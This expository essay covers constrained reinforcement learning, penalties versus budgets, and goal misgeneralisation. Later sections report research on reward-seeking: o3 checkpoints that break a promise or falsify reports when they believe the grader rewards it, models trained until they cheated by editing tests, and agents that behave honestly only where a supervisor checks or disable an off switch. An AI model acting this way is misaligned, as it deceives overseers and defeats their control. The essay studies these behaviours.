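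$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Here $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ is the expected sum of costs over an episode, and $d$ is the cost budget. The robot incurs a cost of 1 per entry, and the hospital sets $d = 0.05$.

The short route returns 6 with one entry per trip, the edge route returns 5 with 0.1 entries, and the long route returns 2 with none. If the robot must take the same route every time, only the long route fits the budget. If it can choose at random before each trip, it can take the edge and long routes half the time each. This averages 0.05 entries per trip, which exactly meets the budget, and returns 3.5 on average. Mixing the short and long routes within the budget returns only 2.2, so the edge–long mixture is the best policy. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy without randomness, but as Roy and colleagues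 note, a constrained one may not.

No fixed penalty makes this mixture the only optimal policy. The table shows the average return after subtracting a penalty $p$ for each entry:

| Penalty $p$ | Edge route | Half and half | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.00 |
| 30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 31 | 1.90 | 1.95 | 2.00 |

The mixture's score is always midway between those of the two routes, so it can't beat both. With a penalty below 30, the agent makes at least twice the permitted number of entries, and with one above 30 it leaves the budget unused. At exactly 30, the two routes and every mixture of them tie, including mixtures that exceed the budget.

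The hospital's preferences also violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change which one is preferred. The hospital prefers the long route to the edge route because the edge route exceeds the budget. If each option is replaced by an even chance of itself or the long route, the long route stays the same and the edge route becomes the half-and-half policy, which the hospital prefers to the long route.

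### How training sets the multiplier

Most algorithms for this problem search for the right penalty during training. They use the Lagrangian, a function that combines the objective with the limit:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$ is the multiplier. The algorithm adjusts the policy to raise $\mathcal{L}$ and the multiplier to lower it. For the policy, $\lambda$ acts as a penalty per violation, since the term $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the multiplier by

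$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the budget and falls while it has budget to spare. With $\eta = 0$ the penalty never moves, so an ordinary fixed penalty is a special case.

Suppose $\eta = 10$ and the robot learns the best policy for the current multiplier before each update. At $\lambda = 0$ it takes the short route, and the update adds $10 \times (1 - 0.05) = 9.5$. It then prefers the edge route, and each update adds 0.5. After 41 more updates $\lambda$ reaches 30, where the edge and long routes tie. If the robot takes the edge route whenever they tie, $\lambda$ rises to 30.5, the robot switches to the long route, and the next update brings $\lambda$ back to 30. From then on the robot alternates between the edge and long routes, and its average cost over these rounds meets the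 budget.

The multiplier also measures how fast the best return rises as the limit loosens. Within this range the best return is $2 + 30d$, so allowing one more entry per 100 trips raises it by 0.3. A manager can use that figure to decide whether the limit is worth keeping.

When the engineers stop training and deploy the latest policy, the robot's behaviour depends on which round they stopped after. If they stop after a round on the edge route, the robot makes 10 entries per 100 trips, twice what the hospital allows. If they stop one round later, it makes no entries but gives up 1.5 of return per trip.

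*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same difficulty in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much as possible of the rest in a third place between them. Choosing evenly between the available moves at every step solves the problem. When the two requirements were turned into weighted rewards, small weights kept the agent in the third place half the time, and a large weight held it in one region permanently. The only weights that avoided both outcomes gave every policy the same reward, so they did not help to find the right one.

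The best value in the constrained problem equals the best value of the Lagrangian at the right multiplier, and every optimal policy for the constrained problem is also optimal at that multiplier. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that a policy can be optimal at that multiplier without being optimal for the constrained problem. At $\lambda = 30$, the robot's tied policies include both the mixture the hospital wants and taking the edge route on every trip.

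They propose to keep updating the multiplier after training. The agent learns a policy that takes the multiplier as an extra input, and the multiplier goes up when the agent falls behind on a requirement and down when it is ahead. They prove that such an agent meets its requirements over the long run with probability one and comes close to the best possible return. In a simulation where the agent had to spend 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, all 100 test runs met every requirement.

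Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) prove a related result in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*. A reward function that stays the same over time cannot express a broad class of problems that includes constrained ones. A running multiplier avoids this limit because it keeps changing the reward.

With a fixed penalty, policies trained with a bonus for randomness can settle on the mixture, because the bonus breaks the tie at $\lambda = 30$ in favour of choosing evenly. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its smoother method of setting the multiplier converges for such policies under mild assumptions.

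In practice, multipliers often swing much more widely than in the robot example. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced violations during training to these swings. The standard update reacts only to the accumulated excess cost, so they added terms for the current excess and for how fast it is changing, as engineers do in a thermostat. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) still reports oscillating multipliers in newer methods that learn from stored experience.

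The designer also has to choose a starting value and a step size. According to *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation for the OmniSafe software library, large values can lead to low reward and small ones to violations. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that how well these methods work depends crucially on the multiplier.

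### Budgets compared with hand-set penalties

Roy and colleagues tested how hard it is to choose penalty weights by hand. Their simulated agent, a stand-in for a video-game character, had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and the agent met this requirement with every one. They then added the rule about forbidden terrain and trained 49 agents, one for each pair of weights. Only two obeyed both rules and did the task well. When they added a third rule, against running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations of weights worked.

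They then replaced the weights with budgets. Each cost was 1 when a behaviour occurred and 0 otherwise, so a designer could write the limit as a frequency, such as spending at most 1% of the time on forbidden terrain. When agents faced only one of the five limits, they met it. When an agent faced all five at once, it obeyed the rules but failed the task completely. Roy and colleagues solved this by adding a sixth requirement, to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and using its multiplier to strengthen the main reward while the agent was still failing. The agent then learned to meet all six requirements. The method also worked with four limits in a larger game world, after up to 50 million steps of training.

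Longer training may explain some of the difference, since the agents with five budgets trained for 10 million steps each and the agents with hand-set penalties for 3 million. Even so, one run of 10 million steps takes far fewer training steps than 343 runs of 3 million. The designer also still had to find a way to balance the rules against the task, as the sixth requirement shows.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* for using constraints across deep learning, saying that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. One of their reasons applies to the robot if the hospital wants it to be predictable and forbids it from choosing routes at random. If the robot also has a 7-step route that returns 3, with slips on 5% of trips, that route uses exactly the permitted budget and is the best permitted route. But no penalty makes it optimal,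 because the edge route beats it at every penalty below 40 and the long route beats it at every penalty above 20.

Ramirez and colleagues also compared how hard fixed penalties and multipliers are to tune. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts examples into classes, to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty weights they tried came within a percentage point of that target, but 15 of 20 step sizes for a multiplier did. The classifier with a multiplier was 84% accurate. Among the fixed-penalty classifiers that met the requirement, the one closest to the target was 74% accurate. They concede that a finer search might have found a suitable weight.

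Finally, they argue that a budget improves accountability. Lowering a penalty weight can look like routine tuning, even if it lets the robot break the rule more often. Raising the budget from 5 entries per 100 trips to 10 obviously changes the rule, and an auditor can compare either figure with what the robot does. This is an advantage over a penalty, although it applies to the training program and its records. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a model can meet its limit on the training data and exceed it on new data.

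### What an average permits

The budget $d$ limits an expected value, and very different behaviours can produce the same expected value. In a fleet of twenty robots, nineteen could stay out of the closed area while the twentieth crosses it on every trip. Or a single robot could follow the rule on ordinary deliveries and break it on every urgent one, if urgent deliveries make up at most 5% of the total. Both patterns meet the hospital's budget of 0.05, although most people would say that the twentieth robot has no rule.

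*Saute RL* (2022) reports this effect in a simulated driving task. An agent trained without any limit had an average safety cost of 19.9 per episode, and in the worst 1% of episodes the cost was at least 68. With Stooke and colleagues' multiplier method, the average fell to 13.7, but the threshold for the worst 1% rose to 83. These figures come from training episodes and from researchers promoting a competing method, but they show that the average can improve while the worst cases get worse.

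The competing method adds the remaining budget to the state. Its reward, described in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), drops to minus infinity once the agent has overspent, so the method aims to keep every episode within budget. In the driving task, the average cost was 0.22 and at least 99% of episodes had no cost, so the remaining episodes averaged 22 or more. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the cost so far to the state and uses it to limit either the probability of overspending or the average cost in the worst cases.

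The hospital could use such a counter to limit every batch of 100 trips to at most 5 entries. The robot would take the edge route until it had slipped five times, then the long route for the rest of the batch. It would still use the edge route on about half its trips.

An operator who wants no violations can set $d = 0$, but the multiplier $\lambda$ can then never fall, because costs are never negative and each update either raises it or leaves it unchanged. This is harmless for the original robot, whose violations stop once $\lambda$ passes 30. If some violations are unavoidable, $\lambda$ keeps growing. Roy and colleagues deliberately produced this situation by ordering an agent never to touch the ground. The multiplier grew without limit, and the agent's performance collapsed. Performance recovered only when they rescaled the multipliers to bound the influence of each. Calvo-Fullana and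 colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover a budget of zero, since it assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit.

### Ranking the rule above the task

A designer can rank the rule strictly above the task instead of setting a budget. The agent first minimises expected violations, then maximises return among the policies that tie for the fewest. Skalse and Abate call this a lexicographic objective. Under it, the hospital robot takes the long route however much a delivery is worth.

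A finite penalty above 30 selects the same route as the strict ranking, but the two can order policies differently when those policies aren't optimal. Suppose one robot refuses every delivery, with a return of 0 and no entries. Another takes the edge route on 1% of trips and the long route otherwise, with a return of 2.03 and 0.001 entries per trip. The strict ranking places the first robot higher. A penalty would have to exceed 2,030 to give the same order, and if the second robot used the edge route on only one trip in 10,000, the penalty would have to exceed 200,000. The required penalty keeps growing as entries become rarer, so no finite value works for every such pair.

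Skalse and Abate prove this in general. If a single reward reproduces a ranking of policies based on several rewards, then so does some weighted sum of those rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, no weighted sum reproduces a strict priority or a budget. They compare whole rankings because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

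Strict priority removes the trade-off that Baum and colleagues object to in penalties, but it can make an agent useless. If people occasionally bump the robot into the closed area, a penalty has to be very large to keep the robot in the pharmacy, but strict priority keeps it there even if the risk is one in a billion.

Estimation errors cause a similar problem. A network might predict 0.0001 entries for one safe route and 0.0002 for another, when the true figure is zero for both. A strict ranking then picks the first route because of that error, whatever the returns. The designer can treat such small differences as ties, but this tolerance is itself a small budget that someone has to set.

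### What remains after training

The usual method uses the multiplier only to weight the training reward, so the deployed robot does not need it or $d$. For the choice at the pharmacy, Q-learning with $\lambda = 30$ gives the robot action values of −24 for the short route and 2 for both the edge route and the long route. The robot would have the same values if a designer had chosen a penalty of 30.

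A reader can't recover the budget from the values either. For any limit between 0 and 10 entries per 100 trips, the multiplier that balances the two routes is 30, so a hospital that allows 2 entries and one that allows 8 would get identical tables. A policy that stores probabilities does differ, taking the edge route on 20% of trips in the first hospital and 80% in the second. To convert those percentages into entries, a reader also has to know how often the robot slips, which depends on the floor.

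Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' agent is an exception, because its limits and multiplier remain readable numbers while it runs. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes a trained model whose multiplier changes from one episode to the next, below a fixed maximum. Staff could read and change the limit in such a system without retraining. But the policy still learns how to respond to the multiplier, and the system needs a working sensor to count violations.

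Suppose the floor wears down until the robot slips on 20% of its trips along the edge. With a running multiplier, the robot would cut its use of the edge route from half its trips to a quarter and stay within the budget. An ordinary trained robot would keep using the edge route for half its trips and enter the closed area on 10 trips in 100, twice the budget its designers wrote into the training program.

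## What training puts into the policy in place of the rule

Suppose the hospital sets a large enough penalty that the trained robot stays out of the closed area on every trip. The robot may have learned to avoid red floors rather than the closed area itself. The closed area always has a red floor in training, so avoiding red produces the same routes and the same returns as avoiding the closed area. The routes would differ only if someone repainted the floor.

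### How one update credits the wrong feature

A very small policy is enough to show how this happens. The robot trains in a simulator on many floor plans. In half of them the short route is open and has a grey floor. In the other half part of the route is closed, with a red floor and a small "closed" sign, both visible from the pharmacy. The robot takes the short route with probability

$$\pi(\text{short}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = b + w_r x_r + w_s x_s.$$

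Here $x_r$ and $x_s$ measure how strongly the camera registers the red floor and the sign. Red fills much of the image, so $x_r = 3$ and $x_s = 1$ when the two are present, and both are 0 otherwise. Training adjusts $b$, $w_r$ and $w_s$, which all start at 0.

REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, makes each update in four steps:

1. The robot chooses a route and finishes the trip, which gives a return.
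2. The algorithm subtracts the average return for that situation. The difference, $A$, is positive if the trip went better than usual and negative if it went worse.
3. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how much a small increase would have raised the log-probability of the chosen route.
4. It changes each weight by that amount, multiplied by $A$ and by a step size $\alpha$.

With a penalty of 10, the short route returns −4 when it is closed, and the long route returns 2. A robot that chooses each route half the time averages −1, so a trip through the closed area has $A = -3$. For this trip, step 3 gives $0.5\,x_r$ for the red weight and $0.5\,x_s$ for the sign weight. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the red weight changes by $0.1 \times (-3) \times 0.5 \times 3 = -0.45$ and the sign weight changes by −0.15. A trip by the long route changes both weights by the same amounts, because $A$ and the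 result of step 3 both switch sign.

The penalty enters this calculation only through $A$, which multiplies the change to every weight by the same factor, so the update doesn't indicate which feature the designer had in mind. Since the red floor and the sign always appear together, the red weight moves three times as far as the sign weight in each update.

Suppose that when training ends, the robot takes an open short route on 98% of trips and a closed one on 2%, so $z = 4$ when the route is open and $z = -4$ when it is closed. The two features together must then lower $z$ by 8. The weights are −2.4 for red and −0.8 for the sign, so red contributes −7.2 and the sign −0.8.

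| Short route | $z$ | Trips that take it |
|---|---|---|
| Open, grey floor (in training) | 4 | 98% |
| Closed, red floor, sign (in training) | −4 | 2% |
| Closed, repainted grey, sign | 3.2 | 96% |
| Open, painted red | −3.2 | 4% |

The robot has learned mainly to avoid red, and only weakly to avoid the sign. If the camera had registered both features equally, the robot would enter the repainted area on half its trips.

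More training on the same floor plans would not help. The average update shrinks as the robot's choice becomes more certain. At 2% it is about a fourteenth of its original size, and it still favours red three to one. The robot also rarely enters red closed areas once it has learned to avoid them, so it collects very little further evidence about what the penalty was for.

### The coin at the end of the level

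*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals*, a 2022 paper by Shah, Varma and colleagues, presents case studies of it. The problem differs from a badly written reward because the agent's behaviour in the new situation scores poorly even on the reward used in training.

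*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known demonstration. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and learned to reach the end reliably.

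The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The 100,000 training levels had varied in almost everything except the coin's position, so training could not separate "get the coin" from "go right".

The coin still had some influence on the trained agents. An agent can run into a coin by accident, so the researchers calculated how often that would happen if the agent couldn't see the coin. The trained agents reached the coin somewhat more often than that, much as the robot keeps a small aversion to the sign.

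The researchers used PPO, which trains a policy together with a value function, and the two learned different things. Across 950 images, the value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made it possible to walk through the end wall, the agent did so all 114 times it reached the wall, although the value estimate peaked just before it. The policy had learned to move right, while the value function assigned high value to being beside the wall, so inspecting the value function would have given the wrong answer about what the policy was pursuing.

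In another game, Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered every key before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. Unlike going right in CoinRun, collecting keys was a real means to the reward in training.

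Langosco and colleagues also proposed a way to tell whether an agent has the wrong goal or is incompetent. It compares how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing some reward with how probable it is if the agent follows a simple fixed response to what it sees. They tried this on paths constructed for a small grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that imitated a lost agent. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments.

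These experiments are about goals, whereas a rule limits how an agent may reach a goal. But training updates the policy in the same way for both, so there is no obvious reason to expect a penalty to become linked to the right feature more reliably than the reward for a coin does.

### Which cases more varied training cured

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in just 2% of CoinRun training levels, agents went for it far more often in the test, and doing so in more levels helped further.

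The problem was harder to fix in a maze, where a simulated mouse trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner wherever the cheese was. The researchers then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The mouse did better as the region grew, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. They report no similar fix for Keys and Chests.

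If the share is small enough, training can produce a policy that pursues the substitute goal everywhere, as Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the substitute goal there can reduce the agent's return under the intended one. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and one floor plan in a thousand is distinguishing. A robot that follows the substitute everywhere loses at most 0.001 on average. Training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.001 of the best return, it could produce this robot's policy. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

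Their remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels. The adversary picks levels where the robot has high *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible return. A robot that avoids only red has a regret of 0 on a red closed area. On a grey closed area it takes the short route and gets −4 when it could have had 2, a regret of 6. On an open red corridor it takes the long route and gets 2 when it could have had 6, a regret of 4. The adversary therefore keeps presenting grey closed areas until the robot stops entering them, and nobody has to know in advance that floor colour is the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever mix of these levels it meets there.

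In the experiments, methods of this kind misgeneralised less than training on randomly sampled levels, but current versions still misgeneralised in some cases. The proof also assumes a simulator that can produce the distinguishing levels and a reward that is correct on them. If every closed area in the simulator has a red floor, for example, the adversary has no such levels to choose.

Engineers might instead notice the problem later and retrain the robot. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a second round of training changes what an agent learned in the first. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and most were trained on one object and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, often objects it had never seen, and recorded which one it reached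 first.

The choices were consistent enough that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Features from the first round kept their value after the second, even when the second object didn't have them. Features that were already valued also hindered the learning of new ones.

The small robot policy behaves similarly. Suppose engineers continue training it on closed areas with grey floors and signs, with enough open routes to keep $b$ at 4. Red is absent from the closed areas, so the red weight gets no updates, while the sign weight falls from −0.8 to −8. The robot now keeps out of the repainted area, but it still avoids an open corridor with a red floor on 96% of trips because the red weight has not changed.

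The evidence conflicts on how to predict which feature an agent will pick up. Brown and Young found that shape usually counted for more than colour. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, choosing by colour rather than shape. The two groups used different objects and networks, and a designer with a third set-up couldn't safely rely on either result.

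### Whether reward itself becomes the goal

Red floors and level ends are features of the environment, but an agent might instead learn to pursue reward itself, since reward trivially always accompanies reward. The difference matters for the argument by Baum and colleagues that a rule instilled by reward is only a penalty to be weighed against gains, because an agent that simply dislikes red doesn't weigh the two.

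Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents will not, in general, make reward their main goal. He defines a reward optimiser, an agent that does have this goal, as one that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He later limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which learn a policy without learning a model of the environment.

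His main example is a robot whose operator presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the robot's tendencies to recognise rubbish, pick it up and carry it to the bin. If the robot later works out that the button drives its training, it could press the button itself. But training has never strengthened any tendency to do that, and the presses would gradually turn it into a robot that no longer cares about rubbish.

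Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects equally for anything that reliably comes with it. If the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that pursue fitness as such.

Some theorems guarantee a return-maximising policy, but they require the agent to try every action in every state. The hospital robot, with its twelve-entry table, can do that, so its behaviour ends up maximising return. Turner points out that an agent in the real world can't try every action, since some would destroy it.

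He originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but withdrew this claim in November 2022 as not true in general. In the small robot policy, for example, all the weights started at zero, so neither the red floor nor the sign influenced the first choice, yet the first update changed both of their weights. An update strengthens whatever would have made a rewarded action more likely, even if it played no part in choosing that action.

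The main reply to Turner is that a model-free algorithm can train a network which itself learns from reward. Suppose the robot has a memory and receives its reward as an input. It makes 20 trips a day, and the short route is closed on half the days, with nothing to show it. Three simple policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Open day | Closed day | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the long route | 40 | 40 | 40 |
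| Always take the short route | 120 | −80 | 20 |
| Try the short route once, then keep to whichever route pays | 120 | 34 | 77 |

REINFORCE favours the third. The robot will then change its route when its reward changes, even after engineers freeze its weights. It has learned to keep the rule only while breaking it is penalised. If the sensor that triggers the penalty for entering the closed area failed, the robot would make one trial trip, receive no penalty, and cross the area for the rest of the day.

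This example shows that using a model-free algorithm doesn't rule out such policies, but it doesn't show that they are common. It works because the robot can observe its reward and training made that observation useful. The example also doesn't settle whether the robot "wants" reward or merely uses it to find out which corridor is open, because its behaviour would be the same either way.

Turner accepted that some agents will care about reward to some degree. He suggested that training on many different tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, because the tasks have reward in common. He also wrote that he had not analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about tests, graders and rewards, and can guess what earns reward even when reward is not one of its inputs.

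### Reward-seeking over one training run

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, have now measured this last case. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automatic process that scores the model's outputs.

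To measure this, the researchers generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, implying that the grader prefers one thing and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the two preferences swapped, to give the copies opposite beliefs. If the model follows the grader, each copy's behaviour should shift towards what its own documents imply the grader prefers.

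The documents need to describe a conflict between the authorities. When documents in early trials described only one authority, models tended to conclude that the others agreed with it, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model was trying to please. They checked the final method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests, but when the users were set against the grader, it was wrong about the user-pleasing model in three tests out of four.

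They then applied it to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For neutral matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the average pull towards the grader's supposed preference across 14 tests grew over the run. Conflicts between the other authorities showed much less change. Of the four tests they examined most closely, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

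One further test involved an actual rule. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete by breaking the promise. The figures show how often it did:

| Checkpoint | Believes grader rewards completion | Believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

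A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern. The late checkpoint could appear to have a firm rule against breaking promises or no such rule, depending on what it believed about its grader.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two openly available models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose with that training from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other.

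This counts against reading Turner's essay as a forecast that language models won't come to pursue reward. The evidence is limited, because the rise comes from a single training run and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. The definition also covers a model that tries to satisfy its grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, so the results don't show that reward is the model's final goal.

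The remedy that worked for CoinRun, randomising the coin's position, is unlikely to work here. It helped because "go right" then sometimes earned less reward than "get the coin". If the model predicts the grader correctly, "do whatever the grader rewards" never earns less than following the intended rule in any training environment. Højmark and colleagues make this point. In the terms of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, no level is distinguishing, so an adversary cannot find one.

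### When something else overrides the action

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and have a shield or a person override forbidden moves. Overrides during training affect what the policy learns. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that the effect depends on the learning algorithm.

Suppose a guard stands where the short route enters the closed area, one step from the pharmacy. On nine attempts out of ten, the guard makes the robot stop, which ends the trip with no further reward but no penalty for trying. A robot trained by Q-learning occasionally gets past and learns that going on is worth 7. Because Q-learning updates from the best next move, the short route keeps its value of 6, and the robot heads for the closed area on every trip even though the guard usually stops it.

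Sarsa is a similar algorithm, but its usual update uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Here the robot goes on one time in ten and stops otherwise, so that value averages 0.7. The short route is then worth −1 + 0.7 = −0.3, less than the long route's 2, so the robot takes the long route.

The Sarsa robot looks better behaved, but it has learned about the guard rather than the rule. If there is also an unguarded 6-step route through the closed area, which returns 4, it will take that route. The Q-learning robot has learned neither the rule nor how to get round the guard. It won't take the unguarded route because it still values the guarded one at 6.

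Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, provided that every action in every state is still carried out often enough. A guard who never fails would break that condition. A variant of Sarsa that updates with the action the policy would have chosen without intervention does the same as Q-learning. Ordinary Sarsa, which they call empirical Sarsa, plans around later interventions but ignores one at the current step. Evolution strategies, which try variants of a policy and favour those with the highest total reward, take interventions fully into account.

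They tested all four on a small task with a deliberately flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Before any real work, a supervisor checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

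| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Reward for its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and the Sarsa variant | reality | exploits | tries to exploit | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | exploits | 3 |

Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found the policy that behaves well where the supervisor looks and exploits the flaw in the reward where doing so earns the most. Langlois and Everitt argue that the policies with the lowest reward may be preferable, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. None of the four algorithms is a policy-gradient method like PPO, so the table doesn't show which kind of policy PPO would produce.

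An agent that ignores overrides can also fail to avoid things that interfere with its actions. In one of two further tests, an agent could disable its off switch to avoid interruption. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small immediate reward, after which random moves often replaced its own. Q-learning and the Sarsa variant left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. None of the four algorithms distinguished a supervisor's interruption from the effect of the whisky, because both replaced the agent's chosen action, so each algorithm either ignored the replacements in both tests or took them into account in both.

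## Predicting behaviour in states that training did not visit

Q-learning changes an entry in the robot's table only when the robot makes the corresponding move, so the entry for an untried move keeps its initial value. The robot uses this value just as it uses a learned one, and nothing in the table distinguishes the two.

Suppose a porter leaves the hospital robot in a store room that it never entered during training. The left-hand door leads back to a permitted corridor, and the right-hand door leads into the closed area. The entries for both doors are still 0, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties, often by taking the first move in a list. If the entries had started at small random numbers, the choice would depend on those instead. Twenty robots with different starting numbers could all take the long route on every ordinary delivery, and about half would still enter the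 closed area from the store room.

Starting numbers matter less on squares that the robot visits often. Suppose it regularly passes a side door into the closed area, and the value of continuing along the corridor has settled at 5. If the entry for the side door started at 0, the robot stays out without ever receiving the penalty there. If the entry started at 20, the robot would have tried the door early in training, received the penalty and lowered the estimate. It had no chance to make that correction in the store room.

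### What a network puts in the gaps

A neural network calculates an output for any input, including states that training did not visit. In those states, the output depends on weights that training adjusted to fit other states.

Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace negative sums with zero. If such a network has a single input, the graph of its output is a line made of straight segments. Training bends the line to fit the data, but beyond the last data point there is no data to fit, and the line eventually continues without bending.

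Suppose the network receives one number, $k$, which counts the squares from the pharmacy along the long route. The ward is at $k = 8$. Training visits squares 0 to 7, where the correct values run from 2 to 9, and the network learns $2 + k$ exactly. The corridor also continues in both directions beyond the route:

| Position | Network's estimate | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 squares behind the pharmacy ($k = -3$) | −1 | −1 |
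| Pharmacy ($k = 0$) | 2 | 2 |
| Last square before the ward ($k = 7$) | 9 | 9 |
| 4 squares past the ward ($k = 12$) | 14 | 6 |

The network's estimate is exactly right behind the pharmacy, because each square further back adds one step to the trip. It is far too high past the ward, and it keeps rising with distance. If the corridor past the ward is closed, a robot left there will drive deeper into it. The network fits the training data perfectly, so the training error does not reveal this problem.

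When an agent uses the highest of several estimates for untried moves, that estimate also tends to be too high. Suppose four moves have the same true value, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The highest estimate is too high unless all four are too low, which happens one time in 16. On average, it is therefore $15/16 - 1/16 = 0.875$ above the true value, even though each individual estimate is unbiased.

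Because Q-learning updates each estimate from the highest one at the next square, eight such squares in a row could make the first estimate 7 too high. If the robot can try the overrated move, it receives less reward than estimated and corrects the error. It can't do this if it learns only from a log of earlier trips, or if training has ended. If no trip in the log entered the closed area, the estimate for entering it includes no penalty, and an accidental high value stays in place.

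### The arithmetic of coverage

*State coverage* is the share of possible states that training visited. Suppose twenty yes-or-no features describe the robot's situation, such as whether each door is open and whether the battery is low. There are then $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible states. In 100,000 training trips of 8 steps each, the robot makes 800,000 decisions, so it can visit at most 76% of the states, even if it never repeats one.

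A settled policy comes nowhere near that limit, because ordinary trips look alike. The table compares three assumptions:

| Assumption about the 800,000 visits | Distinct states visited | Share of all states |
|---|---|---|
| No state repeats | 800,000 | 76% |
| Every visit is a random draw from all states | about 560,000 | 53% |
| Each feature has its usual value 95% of the time, independently | at most about 14,000 | 1.3% |

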